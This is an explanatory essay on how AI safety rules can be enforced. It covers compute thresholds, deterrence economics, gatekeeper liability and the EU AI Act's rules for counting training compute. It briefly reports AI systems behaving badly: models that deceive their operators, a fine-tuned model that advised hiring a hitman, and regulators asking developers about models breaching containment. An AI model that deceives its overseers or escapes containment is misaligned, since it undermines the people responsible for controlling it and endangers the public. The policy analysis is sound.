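# Regulating AI through models, chips and training runs or through developers and users: which rules can be enforced

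## Objects, actors and what enforcement requires

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) to limit the harm it does. Much of this regulation covers everyday uses, such as software that ranks loan applications or job candidates. A newer part covers the most capable general-purpose systems and large-scale harms, such as help with building biological weapons, cyberattacks on many targets at once, and systems that deceive their operators.

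A government can base an AI safety rule on objects or on actors. An object-based rule applies because of a property of a thing, such as the speed of a chip or the amount of computation that went into a model. An actor-based rule applies because of a property of a person or organisation, such as a company's spending or what somebody does with the technology. When the actor is a company, policy writers usually call the rule "entity-based". The choice determines what an authority has to detect, whom it can reach, and what people would have to change to escape the rule.

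### From chip to user

Current AI models are large neural networks, with possibly trillions of nodes according to *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026). A network takes an input, such as a typed question, as a sequence of numbers, performs an enormous number of additions and multiplications on them, and converts the result back into text. Engineers write a learning algorithm rather than the steps themselves. The algorithm adjusts the network by trial and error until it does well at some goal, such as predicting the next word in a sentence. This process produces the model's weights, which are numbers that fit in a computer file. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model.

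A model's weights are hard to inspect. When an aircraft's autopilot fails, engineers can trace the failure to code that a human wrote, but nobody can reliably do the same with a neural network. Hadfield gives the example of a public model further trained on samples of insecure computer code. As expected, it produced insecure code, but it also advised a user unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman.

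Production starts with chips. A handful of companies design and manufacture the advanced ones, and data centre owners buy them in large numbers and wire them together. The owner may be the model's developer or a cloud company that rents out computing. Toner and Fist, reporting on a series of workshops for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, noted that developers typically trained the leading models on tightly connected clusters of the newest chips, in large data centres run by a few companies.

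The developer carries out a training run on such a cluster. The size of a run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, so FLOP here measures the amount of work done, not its speed. A model's training compute is the total over all of training, and a compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict text from a collection that covers much of the internet. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour and strengthens skills such as reasoning. Post-training once took about 1 per cent of training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers put its share at 10 to 20 per cent and many expected it to rise, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). The computing used to run the finished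 model is called inference compute. The same model often does better at a task when it has more inference compute, which gives it more time to reason before answering.

The developer also decides who may hold the weights. It can keep them on computers under its control and let others send requests through a website or a programming interface. This is called a hosted model, and the company that runs it can log what users ask, refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. The developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone with a copy then controls that copy. Other businesses often combine a model with further software ("scaffolding") and sell the result to the public as a product.

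Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, though each statute defines the category differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten of them in the United States in 2025, building systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

### What it means to regulate an object

Legal duties bind people and organisations, not chips or model weights. A rule can use the properties of a model or chip to decide whether a duty arises, or it can use the model or chip to help the authority reach the people around it. Rules for cars do both. Each vehicle has an identification number and an entry in a register, but the owner has to register it and is penalised for failing to.

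Anyone drafting a rule therefore has to settle four things: the trigger, which is the fact that brings the rule into force in a given case; the duty-bearer, who must comply and is punished for not complying; what the duty-bearer must do; and where the authority checks whether it was done. Much of the quarrel over "regulating models" against "regulating companies" is about the trigger alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want rules aimed at large developers, separate the trigger from the substance of a rule. The table also separates out the duty-bearer and the place where compliance is checked. Its $1 billion figure comes from sample statutory wording that Ball and Ramakrishnan offer as an illustration, and the other rows are general types.

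| Rule | Trigger | Duty-bearer | What they must do | Where the authority checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | A model's training compute passes a set number of FLOP | The developer | Notify the authority and test the model | The developer's records, the data centre's logs |
| Chip export licence | The chip's performance and the buyer's country | The exporter | Obtain a licence before shipping | Customs, the seller's books |
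| Model release licence | A plan to release a model with certain abilities | The developer | Obtain approval first | Tests before release |
| Spending trigger | A company spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | That company | Keep up security and risk controls across the firm | Accounts, inspections |
| Ban on a harmful use | Someone uses AI for, say, fraud | The user | Refrain | Victims' complaints, the hosting company's logs |

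All five rows end in a person or a company, and the export licence's trigger already combines an object and an actor, since the same chip may go to one buyer and not to another. Actual legislation mixes the two more thoroughly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used training compute as a trigger and placed duties on developers. The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates systems according to their use, but it adds a compute threshold for the most capable general-purpose models, and the duties attached to that threshold also fall on the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a statute could also use a property of a model as its trigger and then govern the whole company behind it, including matters unrelated to any one model, such as guarding secret algorithms or watching for sabotage by staff.

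The registry that Hadfield and two co-authors proposed in 2023 combines objects and actors in a different way. Its trigger is an object, a model larger than the largest then available, but its duties fall on both developers and commercial buyers. The developer must tell the government, in confidence, how much computing and data went into the model, what tests it ran and what dangers it knows of. Commercial buyers must verify that the model has a valid registration, much as an employer must check that a new employee may lawfully work in the country, and they face penalties if they do not. They do this at the sale, or possibly each time their software calls the model. The government can make lawful buyers stop using a model by suspending its registration.

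Whether a rule can be enforced depends as much on how many people its trigger covers as on the kind of trigger, because an authority can watch ten frontier developers but not every company that posts a job. The trigger in HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, was any use of AI that could materially affect a consumer's access to services or opportunities such as jobs, insurance or credit. Developers, distributors and all business users except small ones would have had to write risk plans and impact assessments. As Ball and Ramakrishnan read it, the bill defined "decision" so broadly that a business that merely advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to give the state an assessment of the site's algorithm.

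Most triggers are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the danger that concerns lawmakers. Using proxies is legitimate, as even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who object to training compute as a trigger, acknowledge. Their comparison with older industries roughly shows when each kind of trigger fits. American law regulates medicines product by product, because development is slow and what the maker does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes it more dangerous. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because a lapse in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe financial product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan place frontier AI with the banks. The comparison fits a model that its developer hosts and keeps updating. A published file of weights seems more like a pill in one respect, because the maker's later conduct doesn't alter the copies already released. Unlike a pill, though,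 a model can still be changed by others, who can retrain it.

### Six tests of enforceability

A rule is enforceable to the extent that an authority can make unwilling people follow it. This breaks down into six questions that apply to any row of the table.

1. Can the authority detect a breach? A crate of chips passes through a port. A conversation with a model on somebody's own computer leaves no trace outside the room.
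2. Can it trace the breach to someone? It may be plain that a fraudster used AI and unclear who the fraudster was.
3. Does its jurisdiction reach that person? A developer with no office, staff or assets in a country has little to fear from that country's courts, unless it wants to sell there.
4. Can it punish enough to matter?
5. Can it stop or reverse the breach? A hosting company can withdraw a model within minutes. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of strangers have copied.
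6. How costly is it to rearrange one's affairs so that the rule no longer applies, or no longer appears to?

The need to trace wrongdoers is the main reason for public enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in the economics survey *law, public enforcement of*, explain that private lawsuits work well where victims know who harmed them, as in most breaches of contract. Where victims do not know, or where the culprit is hard to find, society needs inspectors and prosecutors. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish the culprit who never reaches court, whom legal scholars call the "disappearing defendant", from the defendant who does reach court but cannot pay. Better forensic work helps only with disappearing defendants.

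The sixth question is easy to forget because people who avoid a rule by rearranging their affairs never show up as offenders. Toner and Fist give a warning from finance, where American institutions have to report transactions above $10,000 and many customers have responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones. They expected a compute threshold to give developers the same reason to find creative ways of accounting for the computing behind a model. A rule triggered directly by dangerous abilities creates a worse problem, because a developer can avoid it by not looking for those abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this would cut off information that governments and the public currently depend on developers to produce.

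### When a penalty deters

Whether a punishment is large enough to matter comes down, in its simplest form, to one inequality. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated the offender as a person making an ordinary economic choice, who commits an offence if it offers more expected benefit than the other uses of his time and resources. For an offender who is indifferent to risk and looks only at average gains and losses, a rule deters when

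*p* × *F* > *g*

where *p* is the probability that a breach ends in punishment, *F* is the penalty, and *g* is what the offender gains by the breach.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer saves $40 million by skipping a safety test that the law requires. The authority notices 80 per cent of such breaches, can prove who was responsible in half of those, and has jurisdiction over the culprit in half of the cases it can prove. So *p* is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. If the maximum fine is $100 million, the expected penalty is at most $20 million, and the developer can expect to gain at least $20 million by breaking the law. To remove that gain, Parliament could raise the fine above $200 million, or it could keep the fine at $100 million and pay for enough inspectors and treaties to raise *p* to 50 per cent, which would make the expected penalty $50 million.

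The chance of a penalty depends on detecting the violation, tracing it to the violator and having jurisdiction over them. These probabilities multiply, so if any one is near zero, the chance of a penalty is too. Even perfect detection is useless if no court can reach the violator. A developer may also be able to avoid the rule lawfully. If it can get below the threshold by splitting its training run between two subsidiaries for $5 million, it will pay the $5 million, and the size of the fine will make no difference because the developer has broken no rule.

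Economists often have a different aim from a lawmaker who wants a rule obeyed. In the standard theory, which Polinsky and Shavell trace to Jeremy Bentham in 1789, the right fine equals the harm divided by the probability of punishment, *p*. Someone who faces that fine will do the harmful act only if he gains more than everybody else loses, which is a good outcome under the theory. Suppose skipping the test raises the chance of a $400 million accident from 5 to 20 per cent. The expected harm is $60 million, so if *p* is 20 per cent, the fine should be $300 million. That would deter a developer who gains $40 million by skipping the test but not one who gains $70 million, because the expected fine is only $60 million. The penalty for breaking a ban that is meant to hold for everyone has to be based on the largest gain anyone might make, and nobody knows that figure for frontier AI.

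Becker also concluded that the state should set fines as high as it can and inspect rarely. Doubling the fine and halving the probability leaves *p* × *F* unchanged, and inspections cost money while fines do not. This conclusion will appeal to any authority short of staff, but there are reasons to doubt it. Becker himself reported that people with judicial experience commonly think the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity, and he found no prominent theory that explained this view. Polinsky and Shavell add that very high fines may do more harm than good when people dislike risk.

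Wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions also weaken deterrence. If courts acquit a fraction *a* of guilty defendants and convict a fraction *c* of innocent ones, an offender gains from a breach whenever *g* exceeds *p* × *F* × (1 − *a* − *c*). Wrongful convictions matter because they punish people who comply, which reduces the advantage of complying. If *a* and *c* are both one in ten, deterrence falls by a fifth. This favours triggers that leave little to dispute, though they may have other flaws.

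### Offenders who cannot pay

Once a fine exceeds what the offender owns, increasing it further adds no deterrence. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000, who treats a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000 because he loses the same either way. In the invented case above, suppose the developer is a start-up with assets of $90 million. With *p* at 20 per cent, any fine would cost it at most $18 million on average, and the authority would have to punish more than 44 per cent of breaches to outweigh the $40 million gain. If the company had only $30 million, even certain punishment would not outweigh the gain.

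This depends on a party's assets relative to the possible loss, so it can affect wealthy firms too. Shavell notes that a drug with bad side effects could exhaust even a large enterprise's assets. His main example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that considers building a nuclear plant whose failure could cost billions. The utility may build a plant that it should not build, and then spend too little on safety.

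In the model behind this, *x* is the cost of care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* is the loss if one happens. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A risk-neutral injurer who must pay for every accident, but whose assets *y* are less than *L*, minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. He values avoiding an accident less and so takes less care, and if *y* is small enough he takes none.

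The form of liability changes the result. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any accident he causes; under a negligence rule, he pays only if he took less than the required care. Take a developer with $240 million, the same $40 million test and the same $400 million accident, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening without the test and 5 per cent with it. Under strict liability, the developer skips the test, because skipping it costs an expected $48 million (20 per cent of all it has) and running it costs $52 million (the test plus 5 per cent of all it has). Under the negligence rule, it runs the test, because it then owes nothing more and $40 million is less than $48 million. In this example, a developer needs assets of about $267 million before strict liability makes the test worth running, but only $200 million under negligence. Neither rule changes what the poorest do. But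 Shavell proves that some people who would not take care if they were liable for all harm will do so if meeting a clear standard frees them from liability.

A penalty for the dangerous act can apply before any harm occurs, and it can deter firms that liability for the harm would not. Polinsky and Shavell compare fining a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank with fining it when the tank bursts. The expected harm of the act is smaller than the harm of an accident, so a smaller fine can deter equally well, and more firms can pay it. If inspectors check every model, a fine of a little over $40 million would make the start-up with $90 million run its test, while liability for a $400 million accident would not.

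This is the main reason for having safety rules that apply before anything has gone wrong, whether an object or an actor triggers them. In an earlier article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) lists inability to pay as one of four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation. The others are the chance that the injurer is never sued, the administrative costs, and whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk. Frontier developers know more about the risk than any government does, and a safety regulation is only as good as the authority's understanding of what to require.

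The 1986 article also sets out the limits of other remedies. Compulsory insurance makes the injurer pay, through the premium, for the risk he creates, but it makes him more careful only if the insurer can observe his care. An insurer can verify that a safety device is in place more easily than it can judge how well a utility trains its operators, and a utility with full cover may train them worse than one with its own money at stake. A minimum asset requirement keeps out firms that could have paid for the expected harm, though not for the worst case. Prison deters people who have no money to lose, but it is expensive for the state. The remaining remedy is to hold liable a third party that has assets and some control over what the injurer does.

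### Third parties who can block the wrong

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) set out the theory behind this strategy. It defined gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoer. Kraakman was thinking mainly of the lawyers and accountants without whom a company would struggle to commit securities fraud. Gatekeeping is now common among very large firms. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2021) gives the examples of Facebook, which must monitor app developers' privacy safeguards, and Citibank, which must audit call centres for deceptive selling.

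Kraakman thought gatekeeper duties suitable only under four conditions, which Zittrain (2006) reproduces in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. First, there must be serious misconduct that practicable penalties on the wrongdoer fail to deter. Second, gatekeepers must lack sufficient reasons of their own to prevent it. Third, they must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer's preferences and market alternatives. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce them to detect it at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, whose dealings with the gatekeeper become slower or more suspicious.

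Suppose a cloud company's customer wants to train a large model without telling the authorities. Direct penalties may well fail if the customer is abroad or has few assets. The cloud company earns money from the job and has no strong reason to turn it away. It already measures the customer's use of chips for billing, but to learn what the chips are computing, it would have to look into the customer's private work. Kraakman's third condition, which concerns alternatives, is the hard one to meet. If the customer can take the job to another provider or buy its own chips, a refusal achieves little. The condition holds only at a chokepoint, a stage in the supply chain that few firms control and that others cannot easily go around.

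Whether a stage remains a chokepoint depends partly on how heavy the rule's duties are. Toner and Fist thought it fairly simple to place duties on the owners of large clusters. They suggested light ones, under which owners would check the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of computing and have them state what it is for. They warned that heavy duties might push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, where a regulator would have much more trouble finding them.

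Some gatekeeping roles demand more than others. According to Zittrain, Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who report misconduct to the authorities when they notice it; bouncers, who turn away customers who fail a simple test; and chaperones, who know a client over a long period and influence what it does. A cloud company acts as a whistleblower if it reports every very large training job, and as a bouncer if it refuses customers on an official list. To act as a chaperone, it would have to understand the models its customers are training, which is a lot to expect of a company that rents out computing power.

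A badly designed duty can discourage a gatekeeper from checking. In 1991 an American court held the online service CompuServe not responsible for a defamatory newsletter, partly because the court wrongly believed that the company could not screen what users uploaded. Four years later another court treated a competitor, Prodigy, as a publisher because it tried to screen out objectionable messages. That court acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by screening less, and Congress overrode the decision by statute the following year. Responsibility also weakens when several gatekeepers share one transaction, as Tuch (2016) observes of large business deals in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*. A frontier model involves chip sellers, a cloud company, a developer and a distributor, and each may assume that another is checking.

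The point of control can also disappear. In 2005 the United States Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company whose software let people copy music and films from one another's computers. According to Zittrain, the ruling had no practical effect on the spread or use of such software, because newer file-sharing networks often had no central website or service for a court to shut down. He expected lawmakers to ask software developers next to write programs that they could recall or alter after users had obtained them.

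## Counting training compute: how a threshold is applied

A compute threshold works only if developers and authorities agree on how to count. When they count separately, they must arrive at roughly the same number and agree on which computing belongs to which model.

### Two ways to reach one number

A developer can count from the model or from the chips. Both methods appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), and the Commission accepts either. For most large language models, the first is

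*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters (mainly the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, the words or fragments of words that the model reads in training. The 6 comes from the work done on each token. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

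The second method starts from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *H* × *U* × *L*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *H* is the top speed of each in operations per second, *U* is utilisation (the average share of that speed the chips achieve) and *L* is the length of the run in seconds. Chips run below their top speed on average because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. If 16,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, run at 40 per cent utilisation for 70 days (about 6 million seconds), the training run uses about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

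These could easily be two estimates of the same run, since they differ by less than 10 per cent and the Commission allows an error of 30 per cent. Both are almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and well below the 10^26 that American lawmakers chose. The cluster in the example would pass the European threshold on its nineteenth day and reach the American one after about six months.

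The first formula assumes that every parameter is used to process every token. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for those *P* should include only the parameters used for each token. Repeated data counts each time the model reads it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. A small model can also take more compute to train than a large one. By the Commission's arithmetic, a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while one more than six times its size took only 7.5 × 10^22 because it read far less text.

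Because of the margin of error, a developer who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25 and crossed the European threshold without reporting it.

### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of using this number. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for danger, and that tests of a model's abilities or formal risk estimates would be better. They defend it largely because an authority can get it early and cheaply. A developer has to reserve chips months ahead, so it knows roughly how much compute a run will take before the run begins, whereas nobody can test a model before it exists or count its users before release. The figure is inexpensive to calculate, and a cloud company can confirm it without seeing the developer's data or code. It also rises with the cost of training, so a threshold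 leaves small firms alone.

They add that the number is fairly hard to cheat. With a given design and training method, a developer who uses less compute generally gets a less capable model. Better methods do weaken the link over time, but Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress across the field, not as evasion. (Whether the link to danger is strong enough to begin with is a separate dispute.)

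From this they conclude only that a threshold should determine which developers have to notify the authority and examine their models, and that the results should determine which precautions those developers must take. An authority might order some precautions based on compute alone, but it should be willing to lift them if they prove unnecessary.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler found no standard method for counting training compute. They thought the exact method mattered little because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold each year. That reasoning works for a frontier developer whose next model will exceed the threshold several times over, but less well for a company whose model lands near it, at 9 × 10^24 operations for example. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be near a fixed threshold.

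### The European threshold, step by step

The EU's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. As a first indication, the Commission takes a model to be general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model that can only play chess or transcribe speech doesn't qualify, however much compute its training used. The upper tier starts at 10^25 FLOP, above which the law presumes that a model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones and so poses "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

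The "provider" is whoever places the model on the EU market under its own name, usually the developer, wherever it is based. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU. If a foreign developer clearly rules out use in the EU but another company builds the model into a product sold there, the second company becomes the provider.

The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would have to estimate the model's training compute before starting the main training run. Since 3.6 × 10^25 is above the 10^25 threshold, the developer would have to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, giving the estimate and the method used to calculate it. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute and notify the Commission if the total passes 10^25 or is going to.

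When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. It bears the burden of proof and can submit actual or forecast benchmark results, along with details of the model's design and data. Promises of good safeguards don't help its case, because the Commission takes the view that the provider must still manage a risk that is under control. The duties apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the argument, they end on the day it informs the provider, who must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

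The European Commission can also designate a model that never reached the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If a provider should have notified the Commission and didn't, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

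The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set concerned the safety and security of advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that by late November the office had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which their models had breached containment. These requests all concern how companies handle risk and data, and the rules for counting training compute have yet to be tested publicly.

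The EU amended the Act in 2026 but seems to have kept the threshold. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, and its most significant change was to postpone the rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment software, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, because the Act lets it do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

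France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to spare local firms, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to a change and that tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

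### Two American lines at 10^26

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 instructed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing the largest models. The companies had to disclose the training they were doing or planning, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The secretary was to define in detail which models were covered. Until then, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations would have mattered if developers had switched from floating-point to integer arithmetic.

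*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that around twenty models appeared to have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and that no known model had passed 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, apparently before any publicly known model had reached its threshold.

California's SB 1047 would have covered a model if training exceeded the same threshold of 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It would also have covered a new version of such a model if fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency was to update the threshold from 2027.

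An earlier draft of the bill would also have covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, however little compute it took. The law would then have continued to cover equally capable models as training methods improved, but developers would have had to forecast benchmark scores to know whether it applied to them. Legislators dropped this wording in favor of a plain compute count. In his September 2024 veto message, Governor Newsom questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations rather than a system's actual risks. California's later law, SB 53, also uses the developer's revenue as a criterion.

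### What belongs in the count

The two formulas are straightforward to apply to a single run on a fixed dataset, but developers seldom work that way. They generate some of the training data with other models, abandon runs, merge models and continue training after release. The Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines also specify what to count in a number of cases, though the Commission warns that the list may change.

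| Computing spent on | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that directly adjusts the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges into this one or starts it from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
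| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs this one learns from | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers | No |
| Experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

Excluding the compute used for safety tests makes sense, because counting it would give a developer near the threshold a reason to test less. The rule for synthetic data is harder to defend. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, but none of it counts if the data is public, because nobody could tell the data from other public text. A developer could apparently lower its total by publishing the data it generated, though competitors could then use it too.

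Whether compute from a failed run counts depends on whether any of the run's work is carried into the final model. A developer who abandons a run and keeps only the lessons can leave it out. If a run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, the work up to that copy must be counted because it shaped the final model. The work lost after that copy presumably doesn't count under the general rule. If the 70-day run in the example lost a week this way, the chips would still have performed 3.9 × 10^25 operations, but only about 3.5 × 10^25 would count towards the model's total. An authority that relied on the data centre's logs would get the higher figure.

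Compute is harder to count for reinforcement learning. In this stage the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and is adjusted towards what scored well. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts. The guidelines don't mention these attempts by name, though the rule on private synthetic data seems to cover them. As an invented example, suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 5 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from a tenth of them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Learning takes six, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer who applied the usual formula only to the tokens the model learned from would miss more than three quarters of the total.

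Heim and Koessler would leave out post-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measured only pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent (14 per cent at most in the cases they knew), and that it is impractical to measure again every time a customer adjusts a model. The second argument is weaker now, since Ball and Ramakrishnan reported 10 to 20 per cent for post-training by mid-2025. Leaving post-training out would also encourage developers to shift spending to it. The Commission is probably right to include it, but counting the compute it uses captures only part of its effect. Heim and Koessler themselves say that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, at a small fraction of the cost.

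### When a changed model becomes a new one

The Commission almost never treats further training by the original developer as creating a new model. It counts everything the developer does from the start of the large pretraining run, before and after release, as part of the same model, so the compute total keeps growing. If a developer released a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and kept training it at 2 × 10^23 FLOP a month, the model would reach the threshold after ten months, and the developer would then have to notify the Commission.

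A developer might dispute this, because the Act's recital on what to count refers to work meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", which could be read to exclude anything later. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), fits badly into this scheme. The Commission lists it among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and so defines "model" broadly. That suggests that a small model distilled from a company's own large one might count as the same model, with all the duties of the original. But the annex on counting compute excludes the teacher's training even when the teacher and student are the same model, a rule that makes most sense if a student's compute is normally counted separately.

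Under the Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies another's model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the upper tier, so the rule can be stricter for a company that lacks the figure. A company over the limit only has to document its own changes, unless the original model posed systemic risk. In that case, the law presumes that the new version does too, and the company must also notify the Commission and manage that risk.

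The Commission chose a fraction because teaching a large model something takes more compute than teaching a small one the same thing. SB 1047 would have used a fixed amount. For an original model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the two limits are nearly the same, at 3.3 × 10^25 in Europe and 3 × 10^25 in California. For an original of 10^27 FLOP, the European limit rises to 3.3 × 10^26, while California's would have stayed at 3 × 10^25 until the state agency changed it.

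The Commission concedes that few modifications today use close to a third of the original model's training compute. The rule deliberately spares thousands of small businesses, but it also misses modifications that use little compute and still have large effects. In Hadfield's example, a model began recommending hitmen after further training on insecure code, and that training would not have come close to the threshold.

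### Four gaps and their repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos found four ways in which the American order and the AI Act, as they stood before the Commission's guidelines, allowed a developer to end up with a more capable model than its compute suggests.

- **Fine-tuning.** The order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. They proposed counting it once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, since measurable gains in general performance appear at about that level.
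- **Reuse.** A developer can use an existing model to train another one cheaply. Where both stay below the line, neither law made clear whether the first model's compute counts. They proposed assuming a saving of up to ten times, so that an authority could treat a model trained this way with 2 × 10^24 FLOP as if it had taken up to 2 × 10^25.
- **Expansion.** A developer can also enlarge a trained model and carry on training, which saves between 20 and 76 per cent compared with starting afresh. They would add the saving back.
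- **Inference.** A model with far more inference compute can match one with much more training. They would take this into account as well.

The Commission's guidelines have since dealt with some of this. The developer's own fine-tuning counts in full, and so does the training behind any weights the developer builds on. When a developer expands an existing model, the total therefore includes the compute actually spent, but not the compute saved by not training from scratch. Compute used to train a teacher model does not count, nor does inference compute.

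Adopting all four repairs would have created problems for the Commission. Correcting for savings replaces a count with an estimate, and Pistillo and Villalobos admit that their figures come from experiments not designed to measure such savings. A developer whose count was corrected from 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 would have good grounds to go to court. Inference compute is even harder to include, because it depends on what each user does and a developer can't know it before training. The Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold seems a better way to handle these cases, as long as somebody notices the model.

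### How many models will cross

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. To estimate how many, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, first projected the total computing available for AI. One source put its growth at 3.4 times a year, while past training runs suggested 6.3. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, for an average of about 4.1. They then assumed that 40 per cent of the total would go into training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

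Kumar and Manning next divided this training compute among models of different sizes. In records of 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023, most of the compute consistently went to the largest ones. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 per cent. They assumed that this pattern would hold, varied the share that the single largest run might take, and counted the models above each threshold in many simulated futures.

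In April 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and 2 with more than 10^26. The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (with a 90 per cent chance of between 103 and 306) and 81 above 10^26 (with a 90 per cent chance of between 45 and 148).

These figures are not forecasts of how many models the EU will supervise. Some of the models will never reach the European market, and a video generator may not count as general-purpose. Several releases that share a pretraining run may legally be one model. However, the database omits many less prominent models, and companies that modify a model can become providers too. The projection also relies on trends observed only until 2023.

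As a rough guide, going from 30 models to 165 in under four years means about three new ones a month, with more towards the end. If each took five officials two months to review (invented figures), new models alone would occupy about thirty people. Rechecking older models, whose providers have continuing duties, would take more staff. In September 2026 Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel expected hundreds of models to pass 10^25 within a few years and said that nobody knew how the AI Office would supervise them, according to UDN's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*.

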